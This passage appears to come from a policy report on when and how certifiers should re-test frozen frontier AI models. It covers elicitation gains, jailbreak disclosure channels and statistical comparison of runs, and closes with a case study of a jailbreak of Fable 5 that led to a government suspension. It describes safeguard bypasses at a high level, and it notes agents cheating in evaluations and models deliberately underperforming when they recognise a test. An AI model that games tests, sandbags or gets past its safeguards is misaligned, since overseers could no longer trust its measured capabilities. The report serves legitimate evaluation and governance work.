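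*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) compares regular and event-based audits of companies. Regular reviews reassure outsiders but may come too seldom, and staff may change their behaviour when they expect one. Event-based reviews concentrate on periods of higher risk. A frozen model needs both, because a fixed schedule would not bring the re-test forward if a new scaffold appeared in month two, and an event cannot trigger a re-test if nobody notices it.

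A company may also promise to test more often if progress speeds up, but that promise can't replace a fixed re-test date, because the company could miss the acceleration if it isn't testing.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that each certification list the conditions it depends on and the changes that require a re-evaluation, and that the assurance level drop automatically when one of those changes occurs. The table applies this to changes outside the model. Its thresholds are suggestions for the 2-hour model in the example.

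| Event | Threshold | What the certifier does |
|---|---|---|
| A new method improves a comparable model | Horizon up by 40%, or half a doubling, on unchanged weights | Tries the method on the certified model |
| A much stronger model comes out | It can write scaffolds for older models | Has it build one, and runs a short test |
| Somebody reports a bypass of the safeguards | A second tester reproduces it on the certified version | Re-tests the safeguard claim |
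| Token prices fall | To a third of the price at certification | Takes one doubling off the margin |
| The weights leak | Any confirmed leak | Ends the safeguard claim at once and re-tests for inability, with fine-tuning |

The price threshold comes from the exponent of 0.6, which implies that the horizon doubles when the same money buys slightly more than three times as many tokens. If the certifier's rate *d* already allows for cheaper tokens, only a price drop larger than expected should count. The trigger is unnecessary for a task on which extra tokens stop helping early.

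The release of a stronger model can be a reason to re-test an older one, because the stronger model may write scaffolds that improve the older one's performance. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, whose weights stayed the same. Compared with using no scaffold, those that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself raised its score by 0.17 to 0.22, and on one platform scaffolds by stronger models raised it by 0.31. Different scaffolds also fixed different mistakes, and the best ones together corrected 97% of the model's original errors. However, the strongest scaffolds exploited regularities in the benchmark, so the gains may not carry over to a certifier's tasks. A certifier can check this with little effort by asking the new model to write a scaffold for those tasks.

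### How certifiers find out, and why they often don't

Most news of better elicitation is public. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch the leaderboards of agent benchmarks such as GAIA, SWE-bench and Cybench, as well as GitHub, Reddit, X and new research papers, and re-assess deployed models when a new technique appears. Once people know how to build a scaffold, the method spreads freely. A certifier can watch the same sources, but has to compare leaderboard entries that use the same model, because most changes on a leaderboard come from new models.

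News of jailbreaks spreads much less well. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting one. Both companies run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must be accepted into them. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks the company has since fixed, and the company grades each report by criteria participants can't see. A certifier could therefore renew a safeguard claim that several researchers know is false, because they are forbidden to say so.

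Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either have no vulnerability programme or exclude jailbreaks from it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits is one reason, because a written record of a known danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence.

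Both men have a stake in this. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has tried to report jailbreaks himself. Their first-hand accounts are still useful evidence about the channels, but the suggestion about lawsuits is more speculative.

Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks on Fable 5 is better. Anybody can report through it without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. It pays nothing, and it opened only after the US government had cut off access to Fable 5, days after the model launched, over an alleged cyber jailbreak. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, passes reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC, which has coordinated the repair and disclosure of software flaws since 1988. FLARE-AI works only if developers choose to take part.

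Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports by a common standard, notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once, and publish how long each repair took. Their list of recipients doesn't include private certifiers. Until it does, a certifier can require the developer, as a condition of certification, to pass on every confirmed bypass within a set number of days, including those reported through a bounty programme. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, propose a shared registry of safety cases that would let oversight bodies trace changes and compare systems. If the registry listed the exact model weights each case covers, it would also show which certifications a report affects.

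### Usage logs record the attacks that people made

A developer that monitors a hosted model may offer a year of clean logs instead of a re-test. The logs cover only the people who tried to misuse the model and the methods they used, but a frozen model becomes more dangerous through methods that nobody has used on it yet.

Even when someone does attack, the logs may not show it. If a filter flags 90% of familiar attacks but none of a new kind, the log will show zero attacks of the new kind whether criminals made 500 of them or none. As Shah and colleagues explain, a monitor that catches more misuse tends to flag more harmless requests or make the service slower or more expensive, so a commercial service will accept some misses. A scaffold can also be hard to spot, because it runs on the user's computer and may split a dangerous project into requests that each look ordinary.

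Nobody has complete logs for a model with public weights. Cloud companies could in principle watch for misuse on the machines they rent out, but Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable. Inspecting the content of customers' model use might require advances in confidential computing, which processes data without exposing it to the cloud company. Cloud companies could instead look for unusual surges in computing, but a surge caused by misuse may not stand out.

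When logs show trouble, they are still good evidence of it. One confirmed bypass in real use is enough to trigger a re-test. A rise in blocked attempts suggests that more people are trying, which raises expected harm even if the safeguards are as strong as before.

### Which models to re-test first

Testers who work on a 2024 model have less time for this year's models, which can usually do more damage. Older models' performance also tends to level off early as elicitation improves. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge a related objection to their argument, that the most impressive results from scaffolds have come from models at or near the frontier. If a newer model is just as easy to get and no better protected, a malicious user has little reason to choose the old one, so re-testing it adds little.

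Those conditions often don't hold. A hospital that runs a frozen model depends on that model even when others are on the market. An attacker may prefer an older model that takes minutes to break if newer ones have stronger safeguards. New methods also let weak models catch up with stronger ones. Goemans and colleagues cite Qwen3-4B, a small downloadable model, which matched larger reasoning models such as o3-mini when it used a new way of combining its own answers.

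The computing for a basic re-test is also cheap. AISI and Irregular paid an average of $10 for a run of up to 50 million tokens. At that rate, five attempts at each of a hundred tasks would cost about $5,000, plus the testers' time.

Re-tests would also supply the missing rate. If the model in the example scores 3 hours after a year, and the original methods still give 2, its horizon is doubling about every 20 months. It then has 1.4 doublings left, and the next re-test is due in 26 months. This single measurement of one model would still be better evidence than a forecast based on papers about other models.

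When there isn't time for everything, this order puts the effort where the answer can change most:

1. Hosted models with a credible report of broken safeguards, starting with the most capable. Testers can often confirm the report quickly, and the developer can still repair the filters.
2. Models within one doubling of their limit, starting with those whose misuse or failure would do the most harm.
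3. Models on which several certifications depend, because one re-test can settle all of them.
4. Downloadable models that are still among the strongest anybody can get.
5. Old hosted models that a newer and better-protected one could replace. Retiring such a model may cost less than re-testing it.

Downloadable models come fourth because nobody can recall them, even though they have no safeguards left to rely on. A bad result can still warn defenders, stop more organisations from installing the model, and influence whether the developer releases the weights of its next model. A hosted model whose weights have just leaked belongs near the top of the list, since its certifier may never have tested a fine-tuned copy.

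## Run the re-test so that its results can be compared with the first ones

Suppose a certified model solved 20% of a set of dangerous tasks in its first test and solves 38% a year later. Better methods may have drawn out more capability, but the second team may also have allowed more tokens, used a more lenient grader, or rerun crashes that the first team counted as failures. The certifier can tell these explanations apart only by running the first test again, which requires having kept it.

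### What to keep from the first test

| What to keep | Why the re-test needs it |
|---|---|
| The weights file, its fingerprint and the settings used to run it | To confirm that the model is the same and runs the same way |
| The attacker the test assumed: money, time, skill and access | To match the effort |
| The scaffold's code, prompts and tools, in a form that still runs | To repeat the old procedure |
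| Token budgets, time limits and attempts per task | To separate better methods from more computing |
| Each red-teamer's hours and experience | To compare the effort that attacks took |
| Raw transcripts, including the grader's | To mark the old answers again with a new grader |
| The tasks themselves, unpublished | To ask the same questions without leaking the answers |
| The rule for when to stop looking for better methods | To see whether the first team ran out of ideas or only of time |

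To reproduce the first test, a re-tester needs the model's weights and a record of how the model was run. Companies that host the same model may limit the length of its inputs or round its weights to save memory, and either choice can change what the model can do. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, therefore tells evaluators to record who ran the model and how. It also asks for the exact version of the test code and the settings the team tried and rejected, which would show a re-tester how widely the first team searched. The guidance leaves out red-teaming and covers agents only in part, so a certifier has to add red-team hours and scaffold code to the list.

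The *Frontier Lag* audit suggests how much testers leave out when nobody requires them to report their settings. It covers 18,574 academic papers that tested language models on applied work such as medicine, law and coding, with full text extracted for 4,766. Of those 4,766, 71.9% described their prompting strategy, but only 18.4% gave the date of the evaluation. For models that can reason at length before answering, 21.2% of papers disclosed whether that mode was on. For models that can use tools, 5.6% disclosed whether the model had any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.18%) disclosed every setting that applied to their model. That share rose from 0.60% for papers published in 2023 to 3.00% for those from 2026.

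These were academic papers, not certifications, and a language model did most of the reading. A paper that describes its prompts may also have used poor ones. But a certifier who wants to compare a re-test with a published result will usually find that nobody can repeat the original test.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote its checklist for elicitation experiments so that its own teams' results would be reproducible and comparable. Under the checklist, researchers set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study, and keep tuning data separate from the data used for the final score. They also have to fix egregious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, try all the prompting techniques that could help, and report the methods that failed as well as those that worked. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms. In early 2026, the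 US standards institute, NIST, issued a call for comments on a draft guide. The call, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, likewise describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

Keeping tuning tasks separate from scoring tasks requires a long task list. The international guidance suggests using two to five tasks for exploring, 70–80% of the list for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. On a list of 100 tasks, that leaves at most 30 for the final score, which is enough to detect only large changes. The guidance also says that the absolute number of tasks matters more than the percentages, so a certifier could reserve 100 tasks for final scores and build a separate set for tuning. The second team should tune its methods without seeing the reserved tasks or the first team's transcripts of them.

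### Four runs instead of one

A re-test is much more informative if it runs both the old and new procedures on both the certified model and a reference model, with all four runs done within a few weeks of one another. Running only the new methods on the certified model produces a single number that can be compared only with an old report.

The reference model is another frozen model, ideally one that also took the first test. A downloadable model is a good choice because the certifier can keep a copy that no company can retire. METR (2024), in its guidelines for eliciting a model's full capabilities, recommends running the whole procedure on a reference model to check that the score is in line with reasonable expectations. If others have published a gain from one of the new methods on that model, the second team should be able to reproduce the gain. If the team can't, it has probably set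 the method up badly.

Both procedures use the same tasks and marking, and differ only in how they get answers from the model. Under the international guidance, too, scoring should always be comparable, while prompts and settings may change if the aim is to find a model's best performance. If the original grader was a language model that no longer exists, the new grader can mark the stored transcripts from the first test.

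With invented numbers for 100 tasks, the results might look like this:

| | First test | Old procedure, repeated | New procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified model | 20% | 21% | 38% |
| Reference model | 31% | 30% | 41% |

The first two columns measure drift, meaning any change in the test set-up since the first test. Here both models score almost the same as before. If both had dropped by ten points, the certifier would look for broken tasks or a stricter grader. If only the certified model had dropped, the certifier would check that model's fingerprint and how it was run.

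The gain from new methods is the difference between the last two columns, which is 17 points for the certified model. Comparing 38% with the original 20% would give nearly the same answer here, but only because there was so little drift. Suppose eight tasks had stopped working since the first test, and the model could have solved all eight under either procedure. The repeat would then give 13% and the new procedure 30%. A certifier who compared 30% with the original 20% would report a gain of 10 points, although the new methods still added 17.

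The reference model gained 11 points, so 6 of the 17 points that the certified model gained may be specific to it. A gain shared by both models is a reason to doubt every other certification that relied on the old methods. If the reference model had gained nothing, the certifier would want to know whether the new methods suit only the certified model or whether the team had tuned them only for that model.

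Red-teamers can't repeat an exercise as though they had never done it, so the original procedure has to be changed to re-test a safeguard claim. The certifier can replay the recorded attacks to check whether the safeguards still respond as they did. New red-teamers with the same experience, access and hours can then try attack methods that have become public since the first test. The reference system's filters have to be frozen too, which rules out a rival company's hosted model because it will have been updated.

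The certifier must also know how far the first team had switched off the safeguards. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue for testing every model both with and without safeguards, since tests with safeguards on give only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do. In early 2025 they found that companies rarely reported both results, and that terms such as "low-refusal" had no precise definition. Meta described some of its tests as "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests. If the first team's supposedly unprotected model refused 15 of the 100 tasks and the second team's refuses none, up to 15 percentage points of the gain in score could come from the lack of refusals.

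### Compare the results task by task

A 17-point gain on 100 tasks could be partly luck. If the certifier treats the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the gain is

√(0.21 × 0.79 / 100 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 100) ≈ 0.063,

or about 6 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from 5 to 29 points, so the new methods might have added very little or more than doubled the score.

But the runs used the same tasks. If the list happens to contain many easy ones, both scores go up and the difference between them hardly changes. The formula above ignores this and allows for the luck of the draw twice, as though each team had drawn its own list. Comparing the runs task by task removes most of that luck. For each task, let *d* be 1 if only the new procedure solved it, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 if both or neither did. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI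 Evaluations* (2025) gives the paired standard error as

SE = *SD*(*d*) / √*N*,

where *SD*(*d*) is the standard deviation of these differences and *N* is the number of tasks. Suppose both procedures solved 19 tasks, only the new one solved another 19, only the old one solved 2, and neither solved the other 60. The totals are still 21 and 38, but the standard error is now 4.3 points and the interval runs from 9 to 25. The certifier has narrowed the range by a third without running anything more.

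Pairing helps only if the two procedures tend to succeed on the same tasks, which they usually will when the model is the same. It also lets the certifier start with the transcripts from the 19 tasks that only the new methods solved and the 2 that only the old methods solved.

A model that solves a task on one attempt may fail on the next, and averaging over repeated runs reduces this remaining noise. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), a paired difference was 1.7 times its standard error with one answer per question and 3.5 times after averaging over five consecutive training checkpoints. A frozen model has only one checkpoint, but averaging several runs of it reduces the same kind of noise.

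The calculation assumes that task results are independent. If the 100 tasks are really 20 scenarios with five variants each, and the variants tend to succeed or fail together, they provide little more information than 20 independent tasks would. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors that account for this clustering, including one for paired comparisons.

Comparing the two models' gains is harder than comparing the old and new procedures. If the reference model's 11-point gain has a standard error of 4 points, the 6-point difference between the gains has a standard error of about 5.8. The interval for that difference runs from −5 to 17, so the certifier can't conclude that the certified model benefited more. Halving the standard error would take about 400 tasks. With a typical pattern of disagreements between the first test and its repeat, a measured drift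 of 1 point would also be compatible with a true drift anywhere from −5 to 7.

Four runs allow six pairwise comparisons. If these were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant by luck at the usual 5% level would be about 26%. The certifier should write down beforehand which comparisons matter. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits one statistical model to all the results at once, which handles shared questions, clusters and any number of comparisons. In its test on six downloadable models and 1,497 questions, claims about which model ranked higher held up only after allowing for both the pairing and the number of comparisons. NIST has tried a related approach on 22 frontier models and found that it often estimates the uncertainty more precisely.

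### When to stop looking for better methods

The new procedure is supposed to represent the best that the relevant attacker could do, but testers can always try one more prompt. Shah and colleagues aim for an amount of elicitation comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out. They think making testers work harder than the attacker is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort, but say that how much is appropriate "remains an open question". A certifier still has to choose a stopping rule, and should do so before seeing any results.

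One rule is to match the attacker's resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company 75% for tying its elicitation effort to the resources of the attackers in its threat models, but called for details of those resources and of how much computing went into fine-tuning. The new procedure should assume an attacker with the same money and skill as before, but use today's prices and public methods. The old procedure should keep its original token count.

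A second rule is to stop when more computing no longer raises the score. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of the curve by comparing the score *y* at the full token budget *B* with the score at half of it:

*g* = (*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

The growth rate, *g*, is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues describe growth below 1 point as weak. Suppose the test has 100 tasks, each run once. If the certified model solves 35 tasks with 25 million tokens and 38 with 50 million, *g* is about 10 and the curve is still rising. Even one extra success in the last doubling gives a slope of 3.3, so the curve counts as flat only if that doubling added no successes. Five runs per task, the number McFadyen and colleagues used, make the measure less sensitive to a single success.

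On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so a certifier of cyber capabilities may run out of money before scores level off. Stopping there is acceptable if the budget already exceeds what the assumed attacker could spend. Otherwise the certifier should report the score as a lower bound at that budget. Scores can also level off only because a step limit or timeout stops the agent while it still has tokens left. Even without such limits, scores that have levelled off with one scaffold could rise again with a different one.

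Under METR's guidelines, testers decide when to stop based on why the model fails. They first run it on practice tasks and sort its failures. Some are spurious, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions, and testers must fix all of these. Others are real limitations, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, which testers must try to improve. Trade-offs fall in between, where a fix for one task may cause trouble on another. Testers may stop once they have dealt with every major cause of failure, or with the five most important if new kinds keep appearing. They then run the final tasks, where they repair any spurious failure or count it as a success, and leave real failures as they are.

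METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". The rule is still useful to a certifier because an outsider can check it by reading the transcripts. If the first team counted crashes as failures and the second counts them as successes, the certifier has to mark both sets of transcripts by the same rule before calculating the gain between the two tests.

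Testers are poor judges of whether they have run out of ideas, so METR also suggests asking another team to try to beat the score. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) calls for an independent review of the elicitation report and the transcripts. Reviewers can find mistakes in the first team's work, but a second team that starts from scratch may find something the first never considered.

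Two teams' results also give a rough estimate of how many solvable tasks both have missed, by a method ecologists use to count animals. If the teams solve *A* and *B* tasks, with *S* in common, the estimated number of solvable tasks is *A* × *B* / *S*. Suppose one team gets the model to solve 38 tasks and the other 36. If 33 are the same, the estimate is about 41, and the teams have already solved 41 between them. If only 24 are the same, the estimate is 57, but the teams have solved just 50, so the search should go on. The method assumes that the teams succeed independently, but they read the same papers and find the same tasks easy, so the estimate will tend to be too low.

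### What a complete failure can prove

Some dangerous tasks are so hard that the model never succeeds under either procedure. The rule of three, which gave an upper bound on the share of working jailbreaks in FAR.AI's pool of attacks, applies here too. If all *n* attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance of success per attempt is about 3/*n*, which is 3% for 100 attempts and 1% for 300.

An attacker with a 3% chance of success per attempt has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. To show that an attacker with *k* attempts has at most a small chance *q* of succeeding, a tester needs about 3*k*/*q* failures. The novice with $30,000 could afford about 3,000 runs at AISI's average price of $10. Showing that the novice's chance of success is at most 10% would take 90,000 failed runs and cost about $900,000.

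Few certifiers will pay that. They can learn more from each run by giving credit for partial progress, as Shah and colleagues recommend. A model that never gets past the third of ten steps is much further from success than one that regularly reaches the ninth, even if both have failed 100 times. Partial credit relies on judgement about how hard the remaining steps are, but it is better evidence than recording only that every run failed.

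The bound also covers only the methods tried. A hundred failures with last year's scaffold are not evidence about this year's, so the certifier can't add them to 50 failures with the new one and claim a bound of 2%. The bound for the new scaffold alone is 6%. The attempts also have to be independent and resemble the attacker's. Twenty runs of the same prompt on each of five tasks amount to fewer than 100 independent attempts if the model makes the same mistake every time.

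### How a re-test can mislead

If test tasks leak after a model's training ends, the leak can still raise the frozen model's score, even though the model never saw the answers in training. An agent with internet access may find the solution, someone may fine-tune a copy of the model on it, or the second team may borrow a public scaffold whose author had read the tasks. If the old procedure had no internet access, the leak won't affect the score when that procedure is repeated, so it can look exactly like a gain from new methods. To check for this, the second team can run both procedures on a few fresh tasks of similar difficulty. If the gain comes from the new methods, it should be about as large on the fresh tasks as on the old ones.

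Agents also cheat in ways that don't need a leak, for instance by removing a test that their code fails or finding a solution file left in the test environment. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A scaffold that gives the model more tools and time also gives it more chances to cheat, which would inflate the new score more than the old one. The certifier should search both sets of transcripts with the same detection software and have people check a sample of what it flags.

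A model may also underperform when something in the task suggests a test. The new scaffold might make the test more or less obvious, and that alone could change the score. Testers can count how often the model mentions being tested under each procedure, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may recognize a test without saying so. *Safety case template for frontier AI* treats deliberate underperformance as hypothetical and less relevant to misuse. Comparing the old and new procedures won't reveal such underperformance if the model holds back equally under both. METR's guidelines suggest running the procedure on a password-locked model. If the procedure fails to recover an ability that the testers know this model has, they have little reason to trust it on the certified model.

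A task may depend on a code library or an online service that has since disappeared. This usually lowers the score, which makes the model look safer than it is. The best protection is to store the complete test environment, including copies of any outside services, at the time of certification. If a task breaks anyway, the testers should repair it and run it again under both procedures. If they can't repair it, they should drop it from every column of the comparison, including the first test, and state how many tasks they dropped.

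Finally, a token budget that suited the old methods may be too small for the new ones. A scaffold that runs several copies of the model at once might exhaust the old budget halfway through a task and score below the simple agent it was meant to replace. But if the second team raises the budget, the 17-point gain will reflect both the new scaffold and the extra tokens. A fifth run, with the new scaffold at the old budget, would show how much each contributed. If the certified model scores 27% in that run, the scaffold added 6 points and the extra tokens added the other 11. A score below 21% would suggest that the new scaffold works only with a larger budget, and the certifier would then have to ask whether the assumed attacker could pay for one.

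## Decide whether to confirm, narrow, suspend or withdraw the certification

After a re-test, the certifier has to decide what people may still do with the model. It may have to make the same decision within days of a reported bypass, before anybody has run a full re-test.

| Decision | Finding that justifies it |
|---|---|
| Confirm until a new expiry date | With current methods, even the upper end of the uncertainty range is under the limit, or a new red team needs at least as much effort as the certification states |
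| Shorten the validity | The claim holds, but the margin is shrinking faster than expected |
| Narrow the permitted use or users | The claim fails for some tasks or users and holds for the rest |
| Add safeguards and test again | The claim fails, the developer controls access, and the risk is tolerable during the repair |
| Suspend | Credible evidence suggests that the claim is false, and waiting for certainty could do more harm than an outage |
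| Withdraw | The claim is false, and no repair or narrower use would make it true within a reasonable time |

The EU's Common Criteria scheme allows much the same outcomes. A certifier can combine them, for instance by suspending public access while a few vetted users keep their access.

Suppose the model with a 2-hour horizon and an 8-hour limit is re-tested after a year, and the original methods still give 2 hours but new ones give 4. The inability claim still holds, so the certifier has no reason to suspend the certification. But new methods have doubled the horizon in 12 months, and at that rate it would reach the limit in another 12. If a re-test takes 3 months, the next one has to start within 9 months to finish before then.

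If the new methods had given a result of 10 hours, the inability claim would be false, but the developer of a hosted model could still add filters and apply for certification based on a safeguard claim. The safeguard claim would need its own red-teaming, because the first certification did not assess how well any filter works. Withdrawing certification from a downloadable model does not recall existing copies and mainly warns the organisations that run it.

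Suspension is the hardest decision because the certifier usually has to make it on incomplete evidence. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is false, *H* the harm that a suspension would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost to legitimate users of going without the model. The users bear that cost however the investigation ends, so suspending is worthwhile if

*p* · *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *H*.

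If the preventable harm, *H*, is 20 times the cost of the outage, *C*, a 5% chance that the claim is false is enough to justify suspension. *H* includes only harm that the suspension would prevent, so it is small if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. *C* grows with every week of investigation, so a suspension notice should name the evidence, the test the developer has to pass, and the person who can lift the suspension. Without these, a temporary suspension can become a withdrawal that nobody has justified.

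### Questions to ask about a reported bypass

A second tester should try to reproduce the bypass on the certified version, with the filters that were running when the reporter used it. Developers change filters often, so the report needs to give the date and time of use. An expert in the subject then has to check that the output works, because a model can produce an answer that sounds confident but is useless to an attacker. The success rate also matters, because a bypass that works once in fifty attempts takes an attacker longer than a reliable one and gives the developer more chances to notice.

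*How general is it?* Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. Anthropic's filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak gets only those requests through. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class. "Universal" needs a definition each time it is used. FAR.AI's 75% threshold, for example, applied within a single domain.

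Evaluators can best judge how much a bypass lets the protected model do by comparing it with the same model without safeguards. If the unprotected model completes 40 dangerous tasks and the protected model completes 5 under the bypass, the safeguards still prevent most of the harm, but if it completes 38, they prevent almost none.

If other available models can already provide the same help, the bypass adds little risk. The certification may still be false if it said the filters would block such requests, but the certifier can correct the wording without suspending the certification. If every developer relies on this comparison and each new model's bypass gives only slightly more help than the last, nobody will report a serious increase, even though the total increase over several years may be large.

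*Can the developer patch the weakness, and how would the patch affect legitimate users?* Suppose one request in 100,000 uses the new technique, and a filter that stops it also blocks an extra 0.5% of harmless requests. The filter then blocks about 500 harmless requests for every attack. That may be acceptable if the blocked users get an answer from a slightly weaker model, but not if a hospital's system stops working. A certifier should ask for the increase in false alarms as well as the share of attacks blocked.

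### Three weeks in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. In the month before, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards. By releasing Fable 5, Anthropic in effect certified that the safeguards made the model fit for general use, but the US government overrode that judgement three days later.

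On Friday, June 12, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says the requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees inside the United States. It calls this use of export controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented.

The government's order restricted only some users, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, noted that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. A certifier who may later want to narrow the permitted users should find out beforehand whether the operator can enforce such a limit.

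Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, came back first. On June 26 the government approved it for a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Releasing a less protected model to a short list of known defenders can be safer than releasing a better protected one to the general public. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 with a new filter.

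### The dispute over how serious the bypass was

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the findings. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said a "highly credible trusted partner" had found a jailbreak that enabled harmful applications, according to Spokes Wiki's *US export-control ban on Anthropic models (June 2026)*, a digest of press reports.

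The government had a reasonable security concern. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. If one team had got past the filters within days of launch, officials could not know how far the next team would get. The UK AI Security Institute was testing the model separately. According to an account quoted by SiliconANGLE, its testers spent two extra days extending a jailbreak until it sometimes allowed several malicious steps in a row. It was unclear whether those results influenced the order.

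Anthropic complied but disputed the grounds. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers.

Anthropic later supported its position with tests. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no capability unique to Mythos 5 and given access only to routine defensive work. If that is right, the controls could not have kept this help from foreign attackers, who could have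 used Kimi.

These tests are good evidence about the output in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what else the bypass might have enabled. Anthropic made the comparison and did not report in its post how many attempts or hints the other models needed, and confirming a known flaw is easier than finding it. Anthropic also considers all the jailbreaks reported by June 30 minor, which is hard to reconcile with a jailbreak that sometimes allowed several malicious steps.

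Both sides agreed that Amazon's researchers had got past the filters. They disagreed about *H*, the harm that a suspension could prevent, and had no common scale for measuring it. Anthropic later said that developers had no agreed standard for which findings to treat as urgent, and that governments had none for when to act. The government had not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out, so outsiders could not check its reasoning.

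Some outside critics objected to the suspension itself. On June 15, Infosecurity Magazine ran a story about cybersecurity experts urging the government to lift the ban. Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor, since the Pentagon had named the company a supply-chain risk. But ITPro also reports that Jassy's concerns were about frontier models in general, and that Amazon had reportedly taken its findings to Anthropic first.

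### A filter for one technique

Anthropic says the new filter blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. If the rate were exactly 99%, an attacker would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 independent attempts. But Anthropic says the rare answers that get through are not detailed enough to help a cyberattacker, and its monitoring could detect dozens of blocked requests.

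The filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has not said how many more. Users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic says it will keep refining the filter to reduce these false alarms.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the safeguards before the controls ended. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Their judgment is more reassuring than Anthropic's own, although the public learned of it through Anthropic. But by Anthropic's account, they were praising the earlier safeguards as well as the new ones. Apart from the one technique that the new filter blocks, their praise therefore does not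 explain why Fable 5 was too dangerous to export on June 12 but acceptable on June 30.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* criticised the repair for being so specific. The filter only detects the request and diverts it, so the model can still find the vulnerabilities, and a filter tuned to one known technique "does nothing for the ones not yet found". That is slightly overstated, since a filter can also catch close variants of the attack it learned from. But the criticism is right about the evidence, because a high block rate on the reported technique shows that the developer has closed one route and doesn't show how long a new team would need to find another.

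FAR.AI's July test found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a universal jailbreak has since made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. A certifier who lifts a suspension after a patch should therefore record the block rate on the reported technique separately from the hours of new red-teaming, because only the new red-teaming can support a renewed safeguard claim.

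### A draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: none (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. A scorer rates the jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to get a provisional level.

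| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models give the same help | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes skill and many retries | It works at the first or second try |
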